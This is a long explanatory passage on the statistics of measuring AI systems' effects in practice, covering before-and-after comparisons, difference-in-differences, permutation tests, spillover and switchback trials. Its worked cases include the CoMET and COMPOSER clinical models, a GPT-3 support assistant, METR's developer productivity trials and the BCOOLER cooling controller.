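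The comparison also spans two years, and adjusting for temperature doesn't account for sunshine, wind or changes in the household's habits. The trial's other controller, which planned ahead using a fixed model of the house, was tested more fairly because its days alternated with baseline days during the same winter. It saved 18.1% after adjusting for outdoor temperature and 11.3% after allowing for indoor temperature.

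### The CoMET monitor

CoMET is a display that uses heart and breathing signals to estimate how likely each intensive care patient is to deteriorate. *Impact of predictive analytics based on continuous cardiorespiratory monitoring* (Ruminski, Clark and colleagues, 2019) compared the seven months before a surgical intensive care unit installed the display with the seven months after. The incidence of septic shock, a life-threatening fall in blood pressure caused by infection, halved (p < 0.01 after adjustment for age and severity of illness). In the same hospital's medical intensive care unit, which did not have the display, the incidence fell by 10%, which was not statistically significant.

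*Journal of Clinical Monitoring and Computing end of year summary 2019* (Saugel, Critchley and colleagues, 2020) reports 34 cases in the surgical unit before deployment and 17 after. The unit admitted 840 patients in the first period and 907 in the second. The analysis excluded about 134 and 200 patients, respectively, who were already in shock when they arrived and so could not develop it later. This left about 706 patients at risk before deployment and 707 after.

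If cases occur independently at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. For counts of 34 and 17, the logarithm of their ratio has a standard error of about √(1/34 + 1/17) = 0.297. With equal exposure, the ratio is 0.5 and its logarithm is −0.693, so z is 2.33 and p is about 0.02. The 95% interval for the reduction runs from 10% to 72%. Using all admissions as the exposure would have given p = 0.01 and overstated the evidence.

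Hospital counts often vary more than a Poisson distribution predicts, because infections spread between patients and the mix of patients changes from month to month. This is extra-Poisson variation. If the variance is D times the Poisson value, the standard error grows by √D:

| Variance relative to Poisson (D) | z | p | 95% interval for the ratio of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.33 | 0.02 | 0.28 to 0.90 |
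| 1.5 | 1.91 | 0.06 | 0.24 to 1.02 |
| 2 | 1.65 | 0.10 | 0.22 to 1.14 |
| 3 | 1.35 | 0.18 | 0.18 to 1.37 |

The fall would not be statistically significant if the variance were only 1.42 times the Poisson value. Analysts can estimate this ratio, D, by comparing the scatter of monthly counts around each period's average with that average. But with fourteen months of data, the estimate could easily fall anywhere between about 0.4 and 1.9 even if D were exactly 1.

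Comparing with the medical unit helps less than it seems to, because a significant fall in the surgical unit and a non-significant fall in the medical unit do not show that the surgical unit's fall was larger. On the raw counts, comparing the surgical unit's ratio of 0.5 with the medical unit's 0.9 gives a z of at most 1.98, and that assumes the medical unit's figure has no uncertainty. Including that uncertainty would almost certainly make the difference non-significant.

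Another reason for doubt is that the share of patients excluded because they arrived in shock rose from 16% to 22%, a change that chance would produce only about once in a thousand times. If staff had become quicker to record shock on arrival, some patients who would previously have counted as new cases would have dropped out of the analysis. The share of patients with septic shock, whether on arrival or later, rose from 20% to 24%. Patients may instead have been sicker in the second period, which would make the fall in new cases more impressive, but the counts can't show which explanation is right. Deaths in the unit rose from 55 to 70, which is compatible with chance (p is about 0.36 for the rate per admission). Saugel and colleagues also point out that nobody had publicly fixed the seven-month periods or the choice of outcomes in advance.

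### The COMPOSER sepsis model

COMPOSER predicts sepsis, the body's dangerous response to infection, and alerts nurses in the emergency department when a patient is at risk. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) covers 6,217 patients with sepsis at two emergency departments in San Diego, in the 705 days before the launch in December 2022 and the 145 days after it. The share of these patients who died in hospital fell from 10.3% to 9.5%. A simple test of that difference gives a p-value of about 0.4.

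The published estimate of the benefit is more than twice as large, a reduction in mortality of 1.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5), or 22 lives. It comes from a Bayesian structural time-series model, which describes monthly mortality with a level and a slope that can both drift over time, whereas segmented regression assumes fixed straight lines. The model also includes the season and patients' characteristics, such as age, severity of illness and COVID-19 infection. Boussina and colleagues fitted it to the months before the launch, checked the errors for leftover autocorrelation, and forecast mortality for the following five months. The estimated effect is the difference between the forecast of 11.4% and the actual mortality of 9.5%.

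So 1.1 of the 1.9 points come from a predicted rise in deaths that did not happen. A rise was plausible, because the period after the launch ran from December to April and patients with sepsis tend to do worse in winter. But the data from before the launch covered only two winters, the first missing December, and both were unusual because of the pandemic, so they are a weak basis for predicting the next one. The published p-value of 0.014 is also one-sided, and the usual two-sided value would be about 0.03.

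The death rate could also have fallen partly because more mild cases were counted as sepsis. The definition required a blood culture and at least four days of antibiotics, as well as signs of organ damage, so an alert that prompts staff to test and treat more people could add milder cases and lower the death rate without saving anyone. The departments recorded 7.2 patients with sepsis per day before the launch and 7.9 after it. If the 110 or so extra patients were all mild cases who survived, the death rate without them would have been about 10.5%, no better than before. The evidence does not favour this explanation, because patients' typical severity at onset was the same in both periods, and the growth in cases may be seasonal.

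The result on quality of care is stronger. Staff completed the recommended set of tests and treatments for 53.4% of patients after the launch, compared with 48.3% before it and a forecast of 48.4%. The forecast was almost the same as the earlier rate, so this improvement doesn't depend on a predicted deterioration. But the hospital had also spent six months preparing its staff with training sessions and feedback. Kwong, Nickel and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, add that nurses may have followed the alerts more closely because they knew that researchers were observing them. Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals. Kwong and colleagues suggest this may be because the other treats patients with more complex illnesses.

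Boussina and colleagues had no comparison group from the same months, because both departments started using the model.

### When a simple comparison is enough

A simple before-and-after comparison is enough when the effect is large and sudden and the earlier record is long and stable. In an invented example, a finance department takes an average of 26 hours to match an invoice to an order, and the monthly figure has stayed between 24 and 28 hours for three years. In the first month after the department launches an AI system, the average falls to 2 hours. No trend or seasonal pattern in the earlier record could explain such a drop, so a segmented regression would add nothing.

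An evaluator can check this without assuming independent observations by comparing the change at launch with every earlier month-to-month change. Thirty-six months of records before the launch contain 35 such changes, and the launch adds one more. If the system had no effect and each of the 36 changes was equally likely to be the largest, the chance that the launch change is the largest is 1 in 36, or about 0.03. The evaluator still needs to confirm that the department measures matching time the same way as before, that nothing else changed that month, and that managers did not launch the system in response to an unusually bad month.

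COMPOSER's effect on deaths falls far short of this standard. The departments treated about 220 patients with sepsis a month, so the monthly death rate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points from chance alone. After the launch, the rate fell by 0.8 points. Changes that small are hard to separate from trends and seasonal changes without a comparison group measured over the same months.

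## Comparing with a group that does not have the system

If only half of the support staff get the assistant, the other half are a concurrent control and show what the same months were like without it. Growing experience, a seasonal rush or a new rule for closing tickets will change both groups' averages, and whatever affects both equally cancels out when the evaluator subtracts one group's change from the other's. A concurrent control doesn't correct for differences between the people in the two groups, or for events that affect only one group. The comparison can also mislead if the assistant affects staff who don't have it or causes people to drop out.

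### Difference-in-differences

Evaluators who have earlier records for both groups usually calculate a difference-in-differences, which is the change in the group that got the system minus the change in the group that did not. At the support desk, the twenty people with the assistant averaged 29 minutes per ticket after the launch and the other twenty averaged 30. Suppose that their averages in the year before the launch were 30.6 and 31.2:

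| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the assistant | 30.6 | 29.0 | −1.6 |
| Without the assistant | 31.2 | 30.0 | −1.2 |
| Difference | −0.6 | −1.0 | −0.4 |

A before-and-after comparison gives a saving of 1.6 minutes, and a comparison of the two groups after the launch gives 1 minute. The difference-in-differences is 0.4 minutes, because the users were 0.6 minutes faster than their colleagues before the launch, and the colleagues improved by 1.2 minutes without the assistant.

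The analyst can count each person once by subtracting their earlier average from their later one, then running a t-test on the twenty changes in each group. If the lasting differences between people stay constant, each person's usual speed cancels out and the standard error is about 0.39 minutes instead of 1.44, which gives a t of only about 1.0.

Subtracting earlier averages doesn't always make the estimate more precise. If people's averages have the same variance in both years and a correlation of r between them, the variance of a change is 2(1 − r) times the variance of a single average, so subtracting helps only if r is above 0.5. If staff moved between easy and hard queues every year, r could be below 0.5, and subtracting would then make the estimate noisier.

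### The parallel-trends assumption

The estimate is right only if, without the assistant, both groups' averages would have changed by the same amount. Economists call this the parallel-trends assumption. One group can be faster than the other, as long as the gap would have stayed the same. Nobody can observe how the users would have done without the assistant, so evaluators check whether the gap was stable before the launch. They can plot both groups' monthly averages, or repeat the calculation as if the launch had happened a year earlier and see whether it gives an "effect". An event study estimates the gap in every month relative to the gap in the last month before the launch.

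These checks can miss differences large enough to matter. At the support desk, the midpoints of the two years are 12 months apart, so users' times would only have to fall 0.033 minutes a month faster than their colleagues' to produce the whole 0.4-minute effect. With twenty people per group, the checks would rarely detect such a small difference in trend. An evaluator should therefore report how large a difference in trend is consistent with the earlier data, not just that the difference wasn't significant.

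The estimated effect also depends on the scale of measurement. If a team with the system averages 60 minutes per ticket, a team without it averages 30, and both averages fall by 10%, the reductions are 6 and 3 minutes. A difference-in-differences in minutes then gives an estimated saving of 3 minutes from the system, but on a logarithmic scale the estimated effect is zero.

Regression to the mean also breaks the assumption. In the earlier example, the buildings that got AI controllers would on average have fallen from 130 to 118 on the energy index without them. If the owner's other buildings averaged 95, their expected score would rise to 97. If the controllers had no effect, the difference-in-differences would therefore be −14, which is further from the truth than the plain before-and-after figure of −12. The control buildings should also have scored 130, and ideally they would be chosen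 at random.

### Invented laws and real wages

Even when trends are parallel, the standard error may be wrong. Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan (2004), in *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?*, tested the usual way of calculating it on made-up laws. They used American survey data on the weekly earnings of about 540,000 women in 50 states from 1979 to 1999. In each simulation, they randomly picked 25 states and a year between 1985 and 1995, and pretended that those states had passed a law that year. They then estimated the law's effect on wages, allowing for each state's usual level and each year's national average. They ran at least 200 simulations.

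A correct test would have found a significant effect in about 5% of simulations, but the ordinary calculation on individual women did so in 67.5%. Part of the reason is that women in the same state and year share economic conditions. But when Bertrand and colleagues averaged the women's data into one value per state and year, the rate was still about 44%.

The remaining error came from correlation over time. If a state's economy booms, its wages may stay high for several years. Adjusting for each state's usual level removes permanent differences but not these swings. An invented law that happens to begin as a boom starts therefore seems to raise wages year after year, and the ordinary calculation counts each year as separate evidence. After state and year averages were removed, the correlation between neighbouring years was 0.51, and between years three apart it was still 0.33.

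Bertrand and colleagues confirmed this by inventing laws that applied in ten randomly chosen years instead of in every year after a fixed date. The false-positive rate fell to 5%, because a state's boom years no longer fell mostly on one side of the comparison. Using fewer years of data also lowered the rate. With 50 states, it was 49% for 21 years, 20% for 11, 8% for 5 and about 5% for 2 or 3. These figures come from a version of the test that also resampled the states. Reducing the number of states made little difference, as the first row of the next table shows.

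| Method | 50 states | 20 states | 10 states | 6 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary standard errors | 49% | 39% | 44% | 38% |
| Bootstrap of whole states | 6.5% | 13% | 22.5% | 43.5% |
| Cluster-robust errors, one cluster per state | 6.3% | 5.8% | 8% | 11.5% |
| One average before and one after per state | 5.3% | 5% | 5.3% | 6.8% |

Cluster-robust standard errors reduced the false-positive rate to 6.3% when each state's whole history was one cluster. Making each state and year a separate cluster left the rate at 44%, because this still treated a state's years as independent. Modelling the errors as an AR(1) series reduced the rate only to 24%, because the estimate of the autocorrelation was too low, as in the short series that Turner and colleagues simulated, and the real correlations did not follow an AR(1) pattern.

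The simplest and most reliable fix was to compare one average before with one after, but it missed most real effects. When Bertrand and colleagues added a true 2% rise in wages to the data, this method detected it in 16% of simulations with 50 states and 6.5% with 10. Cluster-robust standard errors detected it in 27% of simulations with 50 states. The ordinary calculation had seemed much more sensitive only because it often gave significant results even when there was no effect.

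Bertrand and colleagues also surveyed 92 difference-in-differences papers published in six economics journals between 1990 and 2000. Serial correlation could have distorted the results of 65 of them, but only five corrected for it, four with the autoregressive method. An AI evaluation with weekly figures from 20 sites over two years has 104 readings per site, far more than the average of 16.5 periods in those papers. Its owners should start from 20 before-and-after changes, one per site, rather than from 2,080 readings.

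### A staged rollout in a support centre

If each site or person gets the system on a different date, there is no single "before" and "after". *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studies such a rollout among 5,172 customer-support workers at a large American software company. An AI assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3 suggested replies while workers chatted with customers. Access spread gradually because the company had a limited budget and two trainers ran all the training. In the average team, the share of active workers with the assistant rose from 5% in October 2020 to 70% in January 2021.

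The main outcome was the number of chats a worker successfully resolved per hour. Workers who never got the assistant averaged 1.7. Those who did get it averaged 2.0 before and 2.5 after, so comparing them with the others afterwards would have overstated the gain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a regression with one observation per worker per month:

yᵢₜ = αᵢ + δₜ + βAIᵢₜ + γXᵢₜ + eᵢₜ

Here αᵢ is worker i's usual productivity and δₜ is whatever affects everyone in month t. AIᵢₜ is 1 if the worker has the assistant that month and 0 otherwise, and Xᵢₜ is how long the worker has been in the job. The coefficient β is the estimated effect. With controls only for month and location, it was 0.47 chats per hour, or 23.9%. Adding controls for individual workers and their experience reduced it to 0.30, or 15.2%, so more than a third of the first estimate came from which workers got access and how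 experienced they were. The standard errors treat each worker's months as one cluster, in line with the wage study. There are plenty of clusters, since 1,636 workers used the assistant.

Staged rollouts can also bias the ordinary regression, because it compares workers who have just got the assistant with everyone else, including colleagues who have had it for months. If those colleagues are still getting better at using it, the regression subtracts their improvement as though it were a general trend, which can make the estimate too low. Newer estimators avoid this by using only workers without the assistant as controls. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results from these estimators and the ordinary regression. Their event study shows a jump in the first month of use, a slight further rise in the second and a stable gain afterwards. A general trend is unlikely to produce a jump that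 follows each worker's own start date.

However, managers chose who attended the training, and they may have picked workers who were about to improve anyway. To allow for this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis using the date a worker's team first got access instead of the worker's own date. The estimated gain rose to 0.55 chats per hour, almost double the main estimate. There is good evidence that the assistant helped, but the 15% estimate depends more on the method than its precision suggests.

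The company had also run a small randomised trial in August 2020, with about 50 workers. The researchers did not know which workers were in its control group, so they compared the workers who got the assistant with everyone who did not. The result was similar to the main one, but the comparison was no longer randomised, so other differences between the groups could have affected it. A company that runs a pilot should record who was in the control group, since this takes almost no effort.

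### Permutation tests for a few sites

Organisations often give a system to whole sites at once, which leaves too few clusters for the usual standard errors to be reliable. Suppose a health service randomly chooses three of six clinics to get an AI scribe. Doctors' writing time per visit then changes by −4.1, −3.2 and −2.6 minutes at those three clinics, and by −1.5, −0.4 and +0.3 minutes at the other three. The difference-in-differences is −2.8 minutes.

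A permutation test compares this difference with the differences that the other possible draws would have produced. There are 20 ways to choose three clinics from six. If the scribe had no effect at any clinic, each clinic's change would have been the same whichever clinics were drawn, so the analyst can calculate the difference for all 20 assignments. The three largest falls were all in the same group, so the real assignment gives the largest possible difference. Swapping the two groups gives an equally large difference in the other direction, so two of the 20 assignments are as extreme as the real one, and the two-sided p-value is 2/20 = 0.10.

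No other result from these six clinics could have given a smaller p-value, however large the scribe's effect. The limit depends only on the number of possible assignments:

| Sites with the system | Sites without it | Possible assignments | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 19 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 17 | 1,140 | 0.0009 |

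In the last two rows the groups differ in size, so swapping them is not a possible assignment, and a single assignment can be the most extreme. Additional control sites therefore help in a permutation test, but they don't fix cluster-robust standard errors. If only a few clusters have the system, adding clusters without it can even make the false-positive rate worse, as MacKinnon and colleagues explain.

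A t-test on the six clinics' changes gives p = 0.015, but it assumes that the changes follow a normal distribution, which three values per group can't confirm. The permutation test doesn't need this assumption, but it does need every assignment to have been equally likely. If managers had chosen the three keenest clinics, the p-value would be based on a random assignment that never happened. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) describes this trade-off and adds that the permutation test addresses a narrower hypothesis, that the system had no effect at any clinic. That hypothesis would be false if the system helped some clinics and harmed others equally, even though its average effect would be zero.

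The idea also works for more complicated analyses. Bertrand and colleagues proposed using their invented laws in this way, counting a real law's estimated effect as significant only if it is larger than nearly all the effects estimated for the invented laws. They reported that this worked at any sample size. In *Placebo inference on treatment effects when the number of clusters is small*, Hagemann (2018) extended such tests to regressions and yes-or-no outcomes, and found that they performed well with as few as three clusters in each group. But six clusters can be split into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so even a one-sided test can't give a p-value below 0.05.

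### Selection and dropout in METR's developer trials

Random assignment makes the two groups comparable when the trial begins, but people still decide whether to take part and whether to finish. Two trials at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, show how much this can matter. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, in which 16 software developers proposed 246 tasks on projects they knew well. For each task, a random draw decided whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%, so a survey without the control tasks would have shown a gain.

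METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools. It included 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) estimate in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase, and by 4% for the new ones, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. They think AI probably sped developers up by then, but they consider the data unreliable for estimating how much.

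The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Other developers submitted tasks but did not finish them if they were randomly assigned to work without AI, and one finished none of these.

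Holding tasks back and abandoning them cause different errors. Suppose half of the developers' tasks are short and half are long. Short tasks take one hour with or without AI, and long ones take five hours without it and three with it. A trial of all the tasks would find averages of 3 hours without AI and 2 hours with it, a saving of one-third. If the developers held back all the long tasks, the trial would find no saving, which would be correct for short tasks but wrong for their work as a whole.

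Now suppose they submit every task but abandon 30 of the 50 long ones they have to do without AI. The average time for tasks finished without AI falls to 150/70, or 2.14 hours, so AI appears to save only 7% of the time. This figure isn't correct for any set of tasks, because the finished tasks in the two groups no longer have the same mix of short and long. Evaluators should report how many of the assigned tasks each group finished, and follow up on the unfinished ones.

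TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, looked for signs of selection in the later data. AI shortened tasks by 6% overall, but by 12% on those where developers had predicted, before random assignment, that it would save them at least an hour. This fits METR's view that AI would have helped more on the missing tasks. Roughly adjusting for those tasks raised the estimate to 20%. But TFD chose the one-hour threshold after trying others, partly because it gave a larger contrast, and deliberately made assumptions that favoured a large speed-up, so the 20% is an illustration rather than a corrected estimate.

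Selection also affected the first trial. One of the participating developers writes in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he did not submit tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The 19% slowdown may therefore not apply to the work that developers kept out of the trial.

METR considered randomising developers instead of tasks, so that each would use AI for everything or for nothing. This would remove much of the reason to hold back some tasks, but even more people might refuse to join, and the trial would have less statistical power because each developer would count only once. Another option is to give everyone the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active work to make a program run faster, using either a newer model, Fable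 5, or an older one, Opus 4.6. People with the newer model reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

Nobody in the pilot had to work without AI, which removes the main reason for refusing to take part. But the result measures the advantage of one model over another, not the advantage of having AI at all. It also comes from a single task, so it can't show whether the speed-up would be similar on other work.

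Surveys need no control group, but people can misjudge how much AI speeds them up, as the first trial showed. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any subgroup, possibly because they had the earlier gap between perceived and measured speed in mind.

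### Spillover between groups

A control group is useful only if the system doesn't affect it. In the support centre, customers went to whichever worker was free and people worked individually, so the assistant probably had little influence on workers without it. If those workers had copied replies that the assistant suggested to their colleagues, they would have improved too, and the estimated effect would have been too small.

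In buildings, spillover can make a system look much better than it is. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, simulated five very cold days in a building in Indiana. An advanced controller heated one quarter of the floor area, and the ordinary controller heated the rest:

| | Ordinary control everywhere | Advanced control in one quarter | Change |
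|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled quarter | $10.17 | $8.34 | −$1.83 |
| Rest of the building | $30.49 | $31.70 | +$1.21 |
| Whole building | $40.66 | $40.04 | −$0.62 |

The controller saved money mostly by letting its quarter get cooler. Heat then flowed into that quarter through the interior walls, and the heating in the rest of the building had to replace it. For every degree the controlled quarter cools, it loses 45 watts less to the outdoors and 90 watts less to its neighbours, so its own heating demand falls by 135 watts. But the neighbours need 90 watts more, so the building saves only 45 watts, about a third of the apparent saving.

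In general, if electricity prices change slowly, the overestimate divided by the true saving equals the rate of heat flow between the controlled area and its neighbours divided by the rate between the controlled area and the outdoors. A room in the middle of a building has no outside walls, so the second rate is zero and any apparent saving comes entirely from its neighbours' heat.

Using the rest of the building as a concurrent control would make the error larger. Costs fell by 18% in the controlled quarter of the building and rose by 4% in the rest, so a difference-in-differences would give a saving of 22%, whereas the whole building saved 1.5%. A permutation test or a better standard error wouldn't reveal the problem, because the two areas did differ by that much.

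These figures come from a simulation with a simplified model of heat flow, and nobody has yet tested the formula in a real building. But the mechanism is ordinary physics and could affect many field studies. Khabbazi and Kircher cite a review of 80 papers on trials in commercial buildings. In 46 of them, the advanced controller ran only part of the building, and none of those 46 accounted for heat from neighbouring areas when reporting savings.

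Khabbazi and Kircher offer a correction that uses the temperatures of the areas and estimates of how easily heat passes between them, although those estimates can be hard to obtain. Metering the whole building is simpler and counts the neighbours' extra heating, but a small saving in one quarter may then be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. If the owner has several buildings, she can give the controller to some whole buildings and use others as controls. Heat then no longer leaks between the groups, but each building counts as only one unit, so she would need at least seven buildings, for example three with the controller and four without, before a permutation test could give a two-sided p-value below 0.05.

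## Randomising when the system is switched on

An owner with only one building has no second building to use as a control, and if the building is split into halves under different controllers, heat leaks between them. Other systems are hard to divide for similar reasons. If a ride-hailing company gives a new dispatch algorithm to half its passengers, both halves still share the same drivers, so a car that the algorithm sends across town is unavailable to everyone else.

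In these cases the evaluator can divide time instead. In a switchback trial, the whole system switches between two conditions many times. Each period under one condition is called a block, and the block is the unit of analysis.

### Why switching suits autocorrelated data

Suppose a meter gives n readings in all, half under each controller. The errors follow the AR(1) model with coefficient φ and variance s², and each switch takes full effect at once. If the old controller runs for the first half of the trial and the new one for the second half, the variance of the estimated difference is

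(4s²/n) × (1 + φ)/(1 − φ)

If the controllers alternate at every reading instead, the error in the estimated difference is 2/n times the sum e₁ − e₂ + e₃ − e₄ and so on. Readings an odd number of steps apart have opposite signs in this sum, so their covariance now reduces the variance. This amounts to replacing φ with −φ, which gives

(4s²/n) × (1 − φ)/(1 + φ)

At φ = 0.5 the last factor is 3 for the single long comparison and 1/3 for the alternating one. The single comparison therefore has nine times the variance and would need nine times as many readings to be as precise. At φ = 0.9 the variance ratio is 361. When the controllers alternate, a disturbance that lasts for several readings affects both about equally, so it largely cancels out.

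*Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (Wen, Shi and colleagues, 2024) shows that frequent switching has this advantage for a wide range of estimators when switches have little lasting effect and the errors are positively correlated. In two datasets from a ride-hailing company, most of the correlations were positive. Precision matters there because such trials seldom last more than two weeks and the effects are usually between 0.5% and 2%. If the errors are uncorrelated, frequent switching brings no gain, and if most of the correlations are negative, switching once a day is better.

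A real cooling plant can't change controllers every hour. If the operator from the earlier example alternates the controllers daily for 60 days, the standard error of the difference is about 5.3 kWh per hour, compared with 9.2 if each controller runs for 30 consecutive days. A t-test on hourly readings would still give a standard error of 2.1, and its false-positive rate would be about 43%. The operator should analyse daily averages, or differences between neighbouring days.

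### The BCOOLER trial

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2021 switchback test of BCOOLER, an AI controller that learns from its own results. DeepMind and Google ran the test with the building-management company Trane at two plants that chill water to cool buildings. Every five minutes, BCOOLER chose 12 settings for each plant, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps running. One plant served several buildings on a university campus, and the other served a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

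At each site, BCOOLER and Trane's rule-based controller alternated daily for about three months. Luo and colleagues dropped the first two hours after each handover. They sorted the remaining hours into bands of outdoor temperature and cooling load, compared the controllers within each band, and averaged the differences, weighted by the time in each band. BCOOLER used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

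Luo and colleagues report no confidence interval. The plant's data arrived at about 300 readings a day, or some 27,000 per site, but each site had only about 90 days to assign. With 45 days per controller, the interval depends on how much daily energy use still varied after the adjustment for weather and load:

| Remaining day-to-day standard deviation | 95% interval around 9% | 95% interval around 13% |
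|---|---|---|
| 10% of average use | 5% to 13% | 9% to 17% |
| 20% of average use | 1% to 17% | 5% to 21% |
| 30% of average use | −4% to 22% | 0% to 26% |

These intervals treat days as independent, which probably makes them a little too wide for an alternating schedule. The savings are probably real, since both sites showed them and the analysis adjusted for weather and load, which heavily affect a chilled-water plant's energy use. The gap between 9% and 13% means little, because even in the first row the difference between the sites has a standard error of 3 percentage points.

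The controller also changed during the trials. Engineers retrained BCOOLER every day on all the data so far, fixed its software, relaxed some of its constraints, and several times altered the program that passed its commands to the equipment. They paused one of the trials for part of August. The measured saving grew over time, and Luo and colleagues suggest this may be due to more training data, the software fixes, and cooler autumn weather that left more room for improvement. Alternation gave every version of BCOOLER its own neighbouring baseline days, so these changes did not bias the comparison as they would in a before-and-after study. But the 9% and 13% are averages over a series of different controllers, not the savings from any single version.

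The reported savings are also averages for one season. The trials ran as the weather turned from warm to cool, and BCOOLER saved less in hot weather and at high load. The figures may also overstate the fall in total energy use if Luo and colleagues averaged percentage savings over time. Suppose the plant spends half its time at 200 kilowatts, where BCOOLER saves 20%, and half at 600 kilowatts, where it saves 5%. The average of those percentages is 12.5%, but the plant's energy use falls by only 8.75%. On the other hand, engineers had tuned the rule-based controller before the trial, so BCOOLER might save more compared with the controller at an average plant.

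Safety rules could also interrupt BCOOLER's days. If BCOOLER broke a constraint by too much or failed to produce an action, the old controller took over until an operator switched BCOOLER back on. An evaluator should count those hours as BCOOLER's, because dropping them would remove the conditions it handled worst, much as developers in METR's study removed tasks by leaving them unfinished.

### Field trials since BCOOLER

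*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes BCOOLER as evidence from two live experiments, not as a broad, lasting rollout. Later work has done more to improve the method than to add large trials of AI controllers. Mulayim and colleagues tested two controllers in the Indiana house, but only the one that planned ahead alternated with baseline days. The learning controller changed during its trial, as BCOOLER did. It updated its model of the house every midnight, and the weight it gave to comfort rose steadily.

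Researchers from Berkeley's Center for the Built Environment tested a software company's control strategy in Chicago by choosing at random, at fixed intervals, whether to run it or the usual strategy. According to the center's *Novel M&V* (2024), the usual before-and-after method takes one to two years and generally gives no measure of uncertainty, and the random switching gave a more accurate answer sooner.

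In a larger test, *Demonstrating the reliability of randomized measurement and verification for switchable control retrofits* added a simulated change in chilled-water temperature to two years of real hourly energy records from 639 buildings, so the true saving was known. Random switching typically needed 36 weeks, compared with 104 for a before-and-after comparison, and its estimates were a median of 74% more accurate. They were also much closer to the true saving when something unrelated changed, such as the number of people in a building. Because the change was simulated, the test covered real variation in energy use but not how real equipment behaves after a switch.

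Daily switching is also an accepted standard for some simpler equipment. The *Advanced Rooftop Controls (ARC) Verification Protocol*, from the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, treats a year of daily cycling between old and new controls as best practice for rooftop units and uses it to judge four cheaper methods.

### Block length and carryover

Short blocks give precise comparisons only if the system responds quickly. Otherwise, the effect of one block's condition can last into the next, which is called carryover. If the new controller lets a building warm up towards the end of its day, the old one has to remove the extra heat the next morning. This makes the new controller look better than it is and the old one look worse. Heat leaking between two halves of a building causes the same error, but here the heat moves from one day to the next.

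Carryover can also hide a saving. Suppose the AI controller really saves 8 kWh per hour, but for the first two hours after each switch the plant behaves as though the previous controller were still running. With 60 days of alternating blocks and φ = 0.9, the results would be:

| Block length | Standard error (kWh) | Average measured saving (kWh) | Readings lost by dropping two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
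| 30 days | 9.2 | 8.0 | 0.3% |
| 3 days | 7.9 | 7.6 | 3% |
| 1 day | 5.3 | 6.7 | 8% |
| 12 hours | 3.1 | 5.3 | 17% |
| 6 hours | 1.7 | 2.7 | 33% |

The six-hour blocks give the most precise estimate, but carryover from the previous block biases it. Dropping the first two hours after each switch removes this bias, and with one-day blocks it discards little of the data. *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024) reaches the same general conclusion that longer carryover favours switching less often, while a larger immediate effect relative to the carryover favours switching more often.

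The evaluator has to know roughly how long carryover lasts. In BCOOLER's plants, a change in water flow took about five minutes, but the order in which the chillers started could change only every few weeks. Luo and colleagues therefore did not let BCOOLER control that order, whose effect could not have been measured with the daily schedule.

Liu and Zhong (2026), in *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments*, describe a test of an assumed carryover duration. If carryover lasts no more than two hours, readings from the third hour of a block onwards should not depend on the condition in the previous block. The test compares those readings, grouped by the previous condition. A significant result shows that two hours is too short, but the test can easily miss a small effect, so a non-significant result doesn't show that two hours is enough. They advise fixing the duration before the trial,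 and warn that their guarantees do not cover choosing it from the same data used to measure the system's effect.

### Fixed or random order

BCOOLER's schedule strictly alternated the two controllers by day. Because a week has an odd number of days, each controller gets each day of the week once a fortnight, which balances quiet Sundays and busy Mondays. But with 12-hour blocks, one controller would run every night and the other every day. *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (Hu, 2026) gives the example of a ride-hailing platform that switches every hour, so that the same condition always gets the morning peak between eight and nine. The evaluator may not know about every cycle, such as deliveries on alternate days, which would line up exactly with daily alternation.

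Fixed alternation also leaves little basis for a permutation test. Only two schedules were possible, one starting with each controller, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.5, and the analyst has to rely on assumptions about the errors instead. If a coin toss decides the order within each pair of days, there are more than a billion possible schedules for 30 pairs.

Randomising has a price when the errors are positively correlated, because some neighbouring days then get the same controller. For the 60-day trial with φ = 0.9 and no carryover:

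| Schedule | Standard error (kWh) |
|---|---|
| One switch, after 30 days | 9.2 |
| Coin toss every day | 7.3 |
| Coin toss for the order within each pair of days | 6.3 |
| Strict daily alternation | 5.3 |

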